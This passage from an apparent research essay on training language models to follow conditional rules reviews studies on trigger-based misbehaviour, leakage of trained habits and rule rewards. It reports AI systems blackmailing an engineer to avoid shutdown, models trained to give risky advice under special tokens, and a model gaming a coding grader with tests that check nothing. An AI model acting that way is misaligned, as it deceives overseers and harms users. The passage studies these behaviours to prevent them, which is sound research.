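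O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to give the unwanted behaviour a trigger with no other meaning. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model and trained the model on synthetic documents in which AI systems behave unsafely only in a special mode marked by that token. They then fine-tuned the model to give risky advice, with the token in the system prompt. If this had worked, the model would have given such advice only when the token was present. The table shows how the model behaved when the system prompt lacked the token but mentioned an ordinary English word for a similar mode.

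| Mode named in the system prompt | Risky advice | Misaligned behaviour on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, all four prompts gave the same rates, 0% and 2%. The team also trained models with GRPO and a grader that rewarded dangerous advice. A prompt that negated the special mode often still triggered the behaviour in these models, and so did English synonyms for the token. The effect varied widely in strength between training runs. These models answered without reasoning first, so a model that reasons about the condition might do better.

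Both studies concern unwanted behaviour under artificial cues, and neither measures adherence to an ordinary rule. They mostly test how far bad behaviour spreads to questions unlike those in training, whereas a disclosure would have much the same wording everywhere. The fine-tuning also included no examples pairing a negated prompt with normal behaviour, so the models had little reason to learn to distinguish being in the special mode from not being in it. A developer can teach this distinction for a disclosure by adding near-miss prompts. Without them, the model might well give the disclosure to a user who writes that they have never lived in the jurisdiction.

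The results are partly encouraging for triggers with new wording. A model that had learned the behaviour under an invented token also showed it when given an English word with a related meaning. A policy that has learned to respond to city names might likewise respond to a school exam. But negated prompts often had the same effect, so the models may have been responding to any mention of the subject.

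### Training the rules and their reasons into the model

Teaching a policy what the rule is and why it exists can help it recognise unfamiliar triggers. An early example is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024. OpenAI had a model reason about written safety rules in its prompt before answering, then removed the rules from the prompt and fine-tuned the model on the reasoning and answers. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a grader that could read the rules. OpenAI wanted the model to recall the relevant rules by itself and reason about whether they applied.

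*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from taking unethical actions in invented dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In these tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

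Training also worked with examples much less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas that resembled the test. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, the model still misbehaved 19% of the time.

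This is Anthropic's account of its training, and it concerns broad values. Whether reasons would help as much with a narrow duty depends on how closely the duty's condition follows from the reason. The soft refusal exists because a person at risk of self-harm may need sympathy and encouragement. A policy that has learned this reason can recognise an unfamiliar expression of despair and distinguish it from a request for malware, which doesn't call for comfort.

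The disclosure is different because the reason for telling users something usually applies just as well outside the legislature's jurisdiction. A policy that has learned only the reason would have grounds to disclose to everyone. It also needs to learn that the legislature's authority ends at the border, and it can't work out where the border is from what users deserve to know.

Broad traits don't have this difficulty, because a developer wants a trait like honesty to spread to every conversation, while a local disclosure should appear only where it applies. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved OpenAI's models on dozens of tests, including in areas that the training did not cover.

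Another approach teaches the rules before fine-tuning. In midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, the model continues to learn by predicting text, but from documents chosen for a purpose. Model spec midtraining, a 2026 method, uses documents that describe how the developer wants the model to behave. According to *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the main finding was that this helps the model generalise better from later fine-tuning, in the direction the developer intended.

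In their own experiments, training on documents led models to show a behaviour that later training never rewarded. They trained two models on documents about fictional characters who each had two unrelated habits. One character explained science in the style of a playful rubber duck and also discouraged people from having human friends. The documents alone produced almost no change in behaviour. When the researchers then fine-tuned the models on one habit, the other appeared in 23–93% of responses to questions designed to reveal it. Models that had not been trained on the documents never showed the second habit after the same fine-tuning.

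This suggests a way for developers to teach several duties while rewarding only one. The documents could describe a chatbot that gives both the disclosure and the retention notice, and later training on the disclosure might then lead the model to give the notice too. This wouldn't contradict the argument about the two worlds, since the documents would differ between them. The model would learn the content of the duty from the documents, and the reward would only help it act on that knowledge.

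Whether the condition would survive is much less certain, because the characters' habits had no conditions comparable to a user's place of residence. Hahm and colleagues also found that habits could become linked even when no document mentioned them together. When one set of documents paired habit A with habit B and another paired B with C, training on A alone brought out C in 64–100% of responses. Similarly, if a model is trained on documents about many countries' laws, a duty that two countries share could link their other duties, and the model could give residents of one country a notice that only the other requires.

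O'Brien and colleagues also note that models struggle to learn negated and conditional statements from documents. This may explain why adding more documents about the special mode eventually made their results worse. The model gave risky advice outside the mode 26% of the time with 300 million tokens of these documents, and 38% of the time with 1.8 billion. The team suggests that the many examples of bad behaviour may have outweighed the statements that confined it to the mode, but did not test this explanation. Documents that describe a disclosure thousands of times might likewise teach the disclosure better than they teach the condition "only for residents".

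### Supplying the rule at run time

A developer can train the policy to apply whatever conditional rule appears in its prompt, instead of training each rule into it. The operator would then write, for example, that if the user lives in jurisdiction D, the response must say how long messages are kept. The policy would not have to learn this duty in training, and the operator could change it on the day the law changes. Stating a rule can help a great deal, as it did in *RuACT*, with the jump from 1.13% to 91.25%.

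A developer could train this skill with rule rewards by putting a different rule in the system prompt of each training conversation. The rubric would require the behaviour in the half of the conversations where the rule's condition holds, and require the response to leave it out in the rest. No single rule has to appear often, because the model practises the same skill on all of them.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* tests whether such a skill transfers to new instructions. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built IFBench, a benchmark of 300 prompts that combine ordinary user requests with 58 new constraints that a program can check. One constraint requires two declarative sentences for every question. For training, they wrote 29 other constraints and added the 25 from an older benchmark. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model with GRPO, sampling 16 responses per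 prompt and rewarding those that met the constraints.

The model's score on the unseen constraints rose from 25.5 to 44.6. Training on more varied constraints helped, and so did combining several in one prompt. But on AlpacaEval 2, which measures the general quality of responses, its score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues observe that the trained models tend to prioritize the constraint over the task, for example when a user asks for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word. An operator wouldn't want a policy to follow notices at the expense of answering the question well.

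Mehta and colleagues found that training with expert-written rubrics carried over to new prompts. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on their 1,000 prompts raised the share of criteria it met on held-out prompts by 15.5 percentage points. The model also gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 points on MultiChallenge, two outside benchmarks.

Training on one set of constraints does not always help a model follow others. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on the constraints of Pyatkin and colleagues barely improved a model's scores on the paper's own benchmark and made it worse on AdvancedIF. The *LIFT* benchmark asks models to write documents in which many constraints apply to a single named section, such as writing it in German or covering a certain event. Pyatkin and colleagues' constraints mostly concern wording and format, so what the model learned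 from them may not extend to constraints on content. A developer's training rules should therefore resemble the duties that matter in deployment and include notices, referrals and refusals.

The table gives average scores from *LIFT* for some of the strongest models of 2026, when constraints apply to named sections and when they apply to the whole response. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Constraints on named sections | Constraints on the whole response |
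|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

These models are good at applying a rule in the place the prompt names. This is easier than following a conditional rule, because the model doesn't have to judge whether a condition holds. The scoring also doesn't detect whether a model applies a constraint outside its section, since it checks each constraint only against its own section. A model that also wrote a neighbouring section in German would lose no points unless another constraint ruled it out. The language model that graded the content constraints agreed only moderately with people (F1 score of 0.73).

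Mehta and colleagues' benchmark includes conditional constraints, but the published scores combine them with the other constraints. In June 2026 the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every criterion on 40.4% of the tasks, followed by GPT-5.5 with 38.7%. Each task has about 21 criteria. If all criteria were equally likely to be met, independently of each other, the best model would meet about 96% of them. At that rate, a mandatory notice would be missing from about one in 25 conversations that require it, which may still be a legal problem.

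The most direct evidence on conditional rules comes from *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which collected system prompts from 50 real applications that use a language model as an agent and wrote realistic user requests for each. The 707 instructions average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, some of which apply only under a condition. The 15 models tested met 46–60% of the plainly stated constraints but only 24–42% of the conditional ones. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and no scores for newer ones appear to have been published.

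To find out why models failed conditional constraints, Qi and colleagues took the failures of four models, deleted the condition and told the model to always follow the constraint. If the model then succeeded, they attributed the original failure to misjudging the condition. Such errors accounted for more than 30% of the failures. For o1-mini, one of the four, that is at least 19 of the 62.5 percentage points it lost on conditional constraints. Without these errors, it would have scored about 56%, close to its 59.8% on plain constraints. The estimate is rough because deleting the condition also simplifies the instruction.

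The benchmark doesn't measure false triggers, because it leaves out constraints whose condition isn't met. A model that followed every constraint regardless of its condition would lose no points for doing so. A model that always made the disclosure would have perfect adherence but a precision of 1 in 10,000 at the illustrative trigger rate.

In the training design described above, the condition holds in half of the conversations, so the policy will act on cues that are far too weak to justify acting when the trigger is rare. The same problem occurs when a developer adds triggered prompts to the training mix. One untested remedy would be to state in each rule how often its trigger occurs and to vary that frequency during training.

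Long lists of rules are another problem. An operator serving 200 jurisdictions, with a 60-word rule for each, would need a 12,000-word system prompt. In Qi and colleagues' tests, models almost never met all the constraints in instructions of more than 6,000 words. Newer models handle large numbers of constraints better, but the constraints still interfere with one another somewhat. In *LIFT*, adding constraints elsewhere in the document lowered GPT-5.5's score on a given section by about 1.5% per step in density, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano's score by 5.5%.

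An operator who knows the user's location can avoid this by inserting only the rule for that place. Otherwise, the policy could look for clues to the location and retrieve the matching rule from a database, but it would still miss the rule if it failed to recognize a clue in new wording.

For a legal notice whose boundary is arbitrary, supplying the rule in the prompt at run time seems better, because the operator controls its content and can withdraw it. Training the model on the reasons for a rule suits cases like the soft refusal, where the reason makes clear who the rule is for. The two approaches can also be combined, so that training on reasons helps the model recognise what a condition means and the prompt supplies the current rule.

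### A test with held-out jurisdictions

A developer can find out what a policy has learned by training it on some jurisdictions and testing it on others. Real laws are unsuitable because the pretraining data may describe them. The test should use real places, so that dialects and school exams can serve as cues, but assign invented duties to those places at random.

Suppose there are 36 places. The developer uses 12 for training, half with a disclosure duty and half with no duty. Of the 24 held-out places, eight have the same disclosure duty, eight have a new duty to give the retention notice, and eight have no duty. The developer also holds out some types of cue, so training might include city names and tax forms but never school exams or dialect words. Some training conversations have a rule in the system prompt and others don't, and these rules include several duties besides the disclosure.

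Each test conversation with a resident is paired with a near miss, such as a conversation with a visitor who uses the same cue. The score is the policy's adherence rate with residents minus its false-trigger rate on the near misses. A policy that always gives the notice scores zero, as does one that never gives it.

| Place and duty | User's cue | Rule in the prompt? | What a high score would show |
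|---|---|---|---|
| Trained place, disclosure | Familiar type | No | The policy learned the rule |
| Trained place, disclosure | New type | No | It responds to residence, beyond the phrases used in training |
| Held-out place, disclosure | Familiar type | Yes | It can extend a known duty to a new place |
| Held-out place, retention notice | Familiar type | Yes | It can apply a conditional rule with new content |
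| Held-out place, either duty | Familiar type | No | It may be giving the notice to residents everywhere, or test data may have leaked into training |

In the last row, the developer should also compare residents of held-out places with and without the duty. Because the duties are random, a sound policy cannot tell these places apart and should give the notice at about the same rate in both. A clear difference would indicate a leak. If the policy gives the notice to residents of all the held-out places, it has learned to give it to anyone living outside the non-duty training places. A more useful response in this row would be to search for the local rule or say that one may exist, and the developer can count these responses separately.

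The remedy depends on which test the policy does poorly on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in trained places the policy scores 93 points on familiar cues and 45 on new ones. It has mostly learned particular phrases, so the training prompts need more varied cues. Suppose instead that it scores 90 points when the prompt extends the disclosure to a new place but only 50 when the prompt contains the retention notice. It has then learned to write the disclosure better than it has learned to apply stated rules, and it needs practice with more kinds of duty.

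Pyatkin and colleagues tested models on the same constraints they had trained on, but with different numbers. For instance, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences was tested on limits of 1 to 20. These models consistently did worse than models trained on the test range, while models trained on a wider range that included the test values did at least as well as those trained on the test range alone. In another experiment, they left whole categories of constraint out of training. Leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered the score most, while leaving out letter case or format constraints barely changed it. Testing with only one set of held-out cues could therefore give a misleading result, so the developer should repeat the experiment with different cues held out.

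The number of places matters more than the number of conversations in each. If the true score varies between places with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over eight held-out places has a standard error of about 7 points, and an average over two has a standard error of about 14, however many conversations the developer runs in each.

The rule's wording needs a separate test from its content. The developer can first reword the rule in the system prompt without changing its meaning, which should leave the policy's behaviour unchanged. The developer can then change only "residents of" to "visitors to", which reverses the correct behaviour in each pair of conversations. A policy that handles the first change but not the second is responding to the rule's topic without following its condition. The models of O'Brien and colleagues may have done this when the prompt negated the special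 mode.

Finally, the system prompt can state that one of the places used in training has repealed its disclosure duty. If the policy still makes the disclosure there, it is following its training instead of the current rule, and the operator would have to retrain it whenever a law changes.

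## When the behaviour appears outside its condition

Training that helps a policy recognise new forms of a trigger can also teach it to show the behaviour when there is no trigger. A behaviour leaks when it appears outside the condition under which the policy learned it. This can happen in conversations that contain no cue, because nothing in training discourages the behaviour there. Leakage differs from the mistakes described earlier, such as disclosing to a tourist who mentions the jurisdiction, where the policy responded to a weak cue.

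### How a reward on some prompts affects the others

Suppose a developer rewards the disclosure in triggered conversations, and the rubrics for all other conversations don't mention it. A policy that discloses only to residents gets the same reward as one that discloses to everyone. Since the same parameters serve all users, the easiest change may be to disclose more often in general. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and others on harmful behaviour, in which fine-tuned models learned the broad version of the behaviour by default.

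Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use a formula from earlier research to describe how prompts affect one another. If a policy $\pi$ trains on $N$ equally weighted prompts, the log-probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'}\operatorname{Cov}\bigl[\,r(x',y'),\;K\bigl((x,y),(x',y')\bigr)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over all prompts $x'$, and the covariance is over the responses $y'$ that the policy might write to each. Here $r$ is the reward, and $K$ measures how much the two prompt-response pairs depend on the same parameters, so that a change in one carries over to the other. If disclosing makes no difference to the reward on a prompt, training on that prompt does not reduce disclosure on other prompts.

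For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the formula becomes simpler. Let $p'$ be the share of triggered prompts in training, $a$ the adherence so far and $f$ the false-trigger rate. Let $\kappa$ be the influence of a triggered conversation on an untriggered one, relative to the influence of another untriggered one. If a correct disclosure gains one point and a wrong one loses one, the log-odds of disclosing in an untriggered conversation change in proportion to

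$$p'\,\kappa\,a(1-a)\;-\;(1-p')\,f(1-f)$$

The first term is the upward push from triggered prompts. The second is the downward push from untriggered prompts, which exists only if the developer scores those prompts. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of both terms but not their direction.

The table uses illustrative numbers, with 5% triggered prompts and an invented $\kappa$ of 0.1.

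| Adherence so far | Upward push | False-trigger rate at which the pushes balance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00045 | 0.05% |
| 50% | 0.00125 | 0.13% |
| 99% | 0.00005 | 0.005% |

Leakage is worst when the policy has half learned the rule. If the developer scores untriggered prompts, leakage should then decline, and in the last row about two-thirds of the disclosures in deployment would be correct. That fraction is optimistic, because wrong disclosures become so rare that the policy would approach the balance very slowly. If the developer doesn't score untriggered prompts, the false-trigger rate rises as long as the policy is learning to disclose, and nothing brings it down afterwards. Raising the share of triggered prompts from 1 in 10,000 to 5% also makes the upward push on this rate 500 times stronger.

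Li and colleagues tested the mechanism on a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, which they trained to multiply single digits. For each of 64 problems, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. When every problem had its own wrong answer, the proportion of rewarded answers that were wrong fell from about 13% before training to 2.5%. When all 64 shared one, this proportion ended at 16% on average, with large differences between runs, and under GRPO it rose by 66 percentage points. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model, so that the problems shared no parameters, the number of problems with the same wrong answer no longer made a clear difference.

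In this experiment, training on the problems that rejected a wrong answer also made that answer less likely on the one problem that accepted it. Similarly, penalties for wrong disclosures may make the policy omit the rare correct ones. The effect should be weaker for disclosures, because the toy model could always earn its reward with the right answer instead, whereas in a triggered conversation only the disclosure earns it. At the two highest learning rates, however, training with the Adam optimiser amplified even the wrong answers that only one problem accepted.

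### OpenAI's goblins

A leak of this kind reached ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company began investigating in November 2025, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar. It found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't seem alarming at the time, but a larger rise followed with GPT-5.4.

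OpenAI then noticed that many of the creatures appeared in conversations where users had selected a personality called "Nerdy". Its system prompt asked for an enthusiastic mentor who uses playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each share of the mentions by the corresponding share of the responses gives the relative rates:

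$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

A Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins as any other response.

The researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs on the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score outputs with either word higher. This explained the goblins in Nerdy conversations, but the company had applied that reward only under the Nerdy prompt.

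To find out whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked creature mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 78 in 10,000 Nerdy responses and 1 in 10,000 others mention a goblin before training. If both rates double, they become 156 and 2, and the ratio is still 78 to 1. A behaviour can therefore stay highly concentrated under its condition while becoming more common outside it. Much of the concentration may come from the prompt's request for playful language, while the reward made creature words more likely everywhere by about the same factor.

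A ratio of 78 would be far too low for a rare rule. If the Nerdy personality had required goblins, their precision would have been 66.7%, because the trigger was present in one of every 40 responses. At the illustrative trigger rate of 1 in 10,000, the same ratio gives

$$\frac{78}{78+9{,}999}\approx 0.8\%$$

Later training can spread a habit further. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward makes a verbal tic more common in the model's outputs, developers reuse some of those outputs for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model becomes more likely to produce the tic. The company found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

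The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. It also removed the reward and filtered the words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. For Codex, the developers added an instruction that discourages creature words.

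The evidence for the cause is strong but observational, since OpenAI doesn't describe training a second model without the Nerdy reward for comparison. The developers also rewarded mentions of goblins by accident while trying to reward playfulness, so they had no reason to penalise them elsewhere. With a legal disclosure, by contrast, the developer knows the required behaviour in advance and can check for it in every conversation.

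### Contexts that resemble the default

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigate why some behaviours spread while others stay in the context where they were trained. They propose that a language model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that answers when there are no special instructions, and that this persona also influences the model's behaviour in other roles. If so, training in a context close to the default should change the model's behaviour everywhere, while training in a more distant context should have a narrower effect.

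They fine-tuned 120 models to test this, one for each combination of two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and passing visible coding tests without solving the problem. The system prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", personas such as an amnesiac and an angel, and a string of random characters. Each model learned one behaviour under one prompt. They then measured narrowness, which is the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts.

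Before training, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each system prompt moved the model from its default. They ran 10,000 web texts through the model with each prompt, averaged its internal activations at the end of the input, and compared the result with the average for no system prompt. When a prompt moved the model further, the behaviour trained under it tended to stay more confined to that prompt. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Its strength varied between behaviours, so they recommend using distance only to rank contexts.

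*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports a related pattern in models that learned reckless behaviour under a special token. The more training had shifted a model's internal state towards recklessness when there was no system prompt, the more the behaviour tended to appear without the token. Rank correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.94 across six combinations of model and task.

This is discouraging for the disclosure, because residents of the jurisdiction use the same assistant as everyone else, so the developer would normally train the rule in a context very close to the default. Adding the user's country to the system prompt may not make the context different enough. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give risky financial advice whenever the system prompt contained a particular session number. On general questions, the model gave misaligned answers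 57.1% of the time with that system prompt and 48.8% of the time with other prompts.

A model's earlier training also affects how often the behaviour appears outside its condition. When Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins only under one of three persona prompts, it did so in 63.8% of responses under the training prompt and 0.4% under other prompts. In a model that had already learned the habit without a system prompt, the same training raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%.

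Earlier training can make a later lesson spread more widely even when the two teach different behaviours. Training on goblins under the default prompt reduced the narrowness of a later lesson in agreeing with wrong answers from 20.7 to 7.4 points. Commercial models get a lot of training in their default context, so a rule that a developer adds late may appear outside its condition more than it would in a fresh model.

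### Penalising changes to the default

The same team tried to contain leakage by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour in the default context. While the model $f_\theta$ learns the task under its training prompt, the penalty compares it with a frozen copy of the original, $f_0$, on prompts without that context:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f_0(\cdot\mid s_{\text{ref}},x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot\mid s_{\text{ref}},x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

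Here $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the default context and $x$ is a user's message. The penalty applies only in the default context, but it also reduced leakage in many others.

The wanted behaviour persisted despite the penalty in supervised fine-tuning. The table averages the rates for risky advice over four triggers (a code string, a date, an unusual persona and the session number). The rates for goblins are from training with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant".

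| Behaviour and model | Penalty | With the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, Llama-3.1-8B | No | 61.4% | 41.5% |
| Misaligned answers, Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 62.7% | 3.1% |
| Goblins, Qwen3-4B | No | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Goblins, Qwen3-4B | Yes | 61.0% | 4.5% |

Adding the original model's default-context answers to the training data worked about as well. Both methods were less effective against cheating on coding tests by Llama-3.1-8B, which still cheated under other prompts about a quarter of the time.

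The results for reinforcement learning are different. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems whose grader had a loophole. The grader ran a test function that the model could write itself and accepted the solution if the function finished without an error, so the model could earn full reward with a test that checked nothing. The rates below are for held-out problems.

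| Training | Cheating with the training prompt | Cheating with no system prompt | Correct solutions with the training prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| GRPO | 49.8% | 41.8% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with the default-context penalty | 0.2% | 0.0% | 44.2% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty in the training context | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.7% |

Across four system prompts, the default-context penalty cut cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2% and kept most of the gain in correct solutions. This is an excellent result if the aim is to prevent cheating. But cheating also disappeared under the training prompt, where it earned reward. If the rewarded behaviour had been the disclosure instead, the policy would have stopped making it even where it was required.

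The team suggests that the difference comes from how the model learns. In supervised fine-tuning, every demonstration shows the behaviour, whatever the penalty does. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce the behaviour itself to earn the reward, and a penalty on the behaviour elsewhere makes it do so less often. The model did keep writing correct solutions under the penalty, but it already wrote many of them before training, and they were acceptable in every context. The experiment therefore has no example of reinforcement learning successfully teaching a conditional behaviour under the penalty.

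A developer could teach the disclosure through demonstrations with the penalty in place, and start rule rewards only once the policy regularly discloses to residents. Zhao and colleagues tested demonstrations and rule rewards separately, so it is unclear whether the disclosure would continue under rule rewards.

Their contexts were also much simpler than a legal trigger. Each was a system prompt repeated word for word in every training example, and the model never had to work out from a conversation whether a condition held. The session-number tests included no other session numbers, so a model that responded to any number would have done just as well. The researchers acknowledge that a context can also build up over several turns or follow from how a user frames a question, and they leave open whether their findings apply in those cases.

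If the trigger is in the user's message, the developer would have to apply the penalty only to conversations labelled as untriggered, because otherwise it would directly discourage the disclosure when the trigger is present. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* uses a similar penalty and gives prompts without a trigger five times the weight of prompts with a wrong one.

### When training changes other traits

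Even when a disclosure appears only under its condition, the training can change other behaviour, such as how cautiously the policy answers legal questions. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects for 24 broad traits, including sycophancy, cooperation and power-seeking. They strengthened one trait at a time in three models, using system prompts, examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, then measured all the others. The GRPO reward was a grader's score for the trait.

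In the 237 runs where the target trait changed enough to count as a success, the average change in the other traits was typically about a quarter of the change in the target (median ratio 0.27 on a standardised log-odds scale). Stronger training on the target tended to cause larger side effects. Some were unwelcome, as when fine-tuning models to be cooperative made them more likely to comply with harmful requests.

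Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO changed different traits. The correlation between their side effects was 0.42, compared with 0.63 when the team used GRPO's results on two models to predict those on the third. Each combination of trait, method and model had a single run, so chance may account for part of the gap, and the GRPO runs were short, with at most 15 updates. Still, the difference is a reason for caution about the findings on default contexts, because all 120 of those models learned from example answers. The same rule taught with rewards might leak into different contexts, or to a different degree.

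Fine-tuning on answers that expressed no particular trait also changed the models. Qwen3.5-9B drifted back towards its state before assistant training and became a little more willing to comply with harmful requests. To find out what the disclosure rule changed, a developer should therefore compare the policy with one given the same amount of training without the rule.

These are broad traits that a model can show in almost any conversation, so a ratio of 0.27 does not predict how often a model would give a disclosure to the wrong users. But it suggests that searching for the disclosure's wording would miss some effects of training the model to give it.

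### Choosing between remedies

Scoring untriggered prompts deals with the cause most directly. For a disclosure with fixed wording, the check can be a text search, which takes almost no compute to run on every response. The developer doesn't need to add many special prompts to the training mix, because ordinary conversations already show whether the disclosure is spreading. Those conversations should use many different system prompts, because a penalty applied only under common ones could leave the behaviour in place under rarer ones, much as in the experiments on conditional misalignment.

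Scoring discourages wrong disclosures less as they become rarer, so it works well when they occur several percent of the time but poorly when they occur 1 time in 10,000. At that lower rate, near-miss prompts become more useful. Scoring also can't stop a habit that nobody has noticed. OpenAI's developers could have penalised mentions of goblins outside the Nerdy personality from the start only if they had known to look for them.

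A default-context penalty also covers unnoticed habits, because it compares the probabilities of all words with those of the original model. This makes it the better protection against accidents like the goblins. But it also discourages useful changes, so it works against the rest of the training if the developer is improving the model's ordinary answers in the same run. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, a strong penalty for departing from the original model, applied to every prompt, stopped training from suppressing wrong answers that were rarely accepted, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

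Ordinary training settings offer less control than one might expect. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one topic and tested them on others. When training could change all the layers, the rate on the training topic and the rate on another topic followed nearly the same line for different models and settings:

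$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{rate elsewhere})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{rate on the training topic})$$

$\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) mostly moved a model along the line. These changes reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model had learned.

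Training only the last few layers flattened the line for unsafe advice. When the models learned from medical questions, the slope for advice on home repairs was 0.37 with training in the last three layers and 0.63 with training in the first three. The choice of layers made little difference for flattery, which spread almost completely either way.

Suppose a disclosure followed such a line, with a false-trigger rate of 0.1% at 50% adherence. Raising adherence to 95% would increase the false-trigger rate to about 2% at the steeper slope and 0.7% at the flatter one. If 1 in 10,000 prompts triggered the rule, precision would be only about 1.4% even at the flatter slope. Mukherjee and colleagues trained their models without examples that discouraged the behaviour on other topics, so scoring untriggered prompts could give much higher precision.

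Developers can keep a leak from passing to the next model by filtering the outputs they reuse for training. Suppose a developer plans to fine-tune a new model on 100,000 ordinary conversations from the model in the first section, which discloses in 95% of triggered conversations and 0.1% of others. Those conversations would include nine or ten correct disclosures and about 100 wrong ones. Without filtering, they would teach the new model to disclose mostly to the wrong people. A text search can remove every disclosure, including the correct ones, so the developer then has to add back examples with reliable labels.

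A filter is less dependable when the leaked habit has no fixed wording. One that deletes "goblin", for example, misses raccoons and pigeons. A model can also pass on a habit through outputs that don't visibly contain it. *A balloon effect* (2026) examines models that pass on hidden traits, such as a fondness for an animal, and finds that when one channel is banned, the trait gets through by another. Removing the reward that causes the habit is therefore safer than relying on filtering the outputs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, which could help developers find such a reward before they start training the next model.

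Once a leaking model is in use, the quickest fix is an instruction in the system prompt, as in Codex, but it may work only partly. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, without a system prompt, to accept every harmful request in their test. Adding a system prompt telling it to refuse such requests cut acceptance to 26.2%, but the original model had accepted none. An instruction that prevented three-quarters of wrong disclosures would reduce a false-trigger rate of 0.1% to 0.025%. Even if adherence stayed at 95%, only about 28% of disclosures would then be correct.

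## Conflicts with neighbouring rules in the combined reward

Training adds the rewards for different rules together, so even if a rule applies only when its condition is met, the reward for another rule that applies to the same response can outweigh it. Some neighbouring rules require the opposite behaviour in conversations that look much the same.

### Hard and soft refusals

The two refusal styles in Mu and colleagues' work conflict in this way on prompts such as "How can I kill myself?" This prompt calls for a soft refusal, but a classifier could mistake it for one that calls for a hard refusal.

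The table shows how well two answers to this prompt follow both sets of rules. The warm answer is the ideal one described earlier, which offers sympathy and suggests seeing a mental health professional. The curt answer is "Sorry, but I can't help you with that", which the team marked as ideal when a user asked how to build a bomb.

| Statement about the response | Hard-refusal rules | Soft-refusal rules | Warm answer | Curt answer |
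|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a short apology | Required | Not used | Yes | Yes |
| States that the model can't comply | Required | Desired | Yes | Yes |
| Adds content beyond a brief refusal | Forbidden | Not used | Yes | No |
| Encourages professional help | Undesired | Required | Yes | No |
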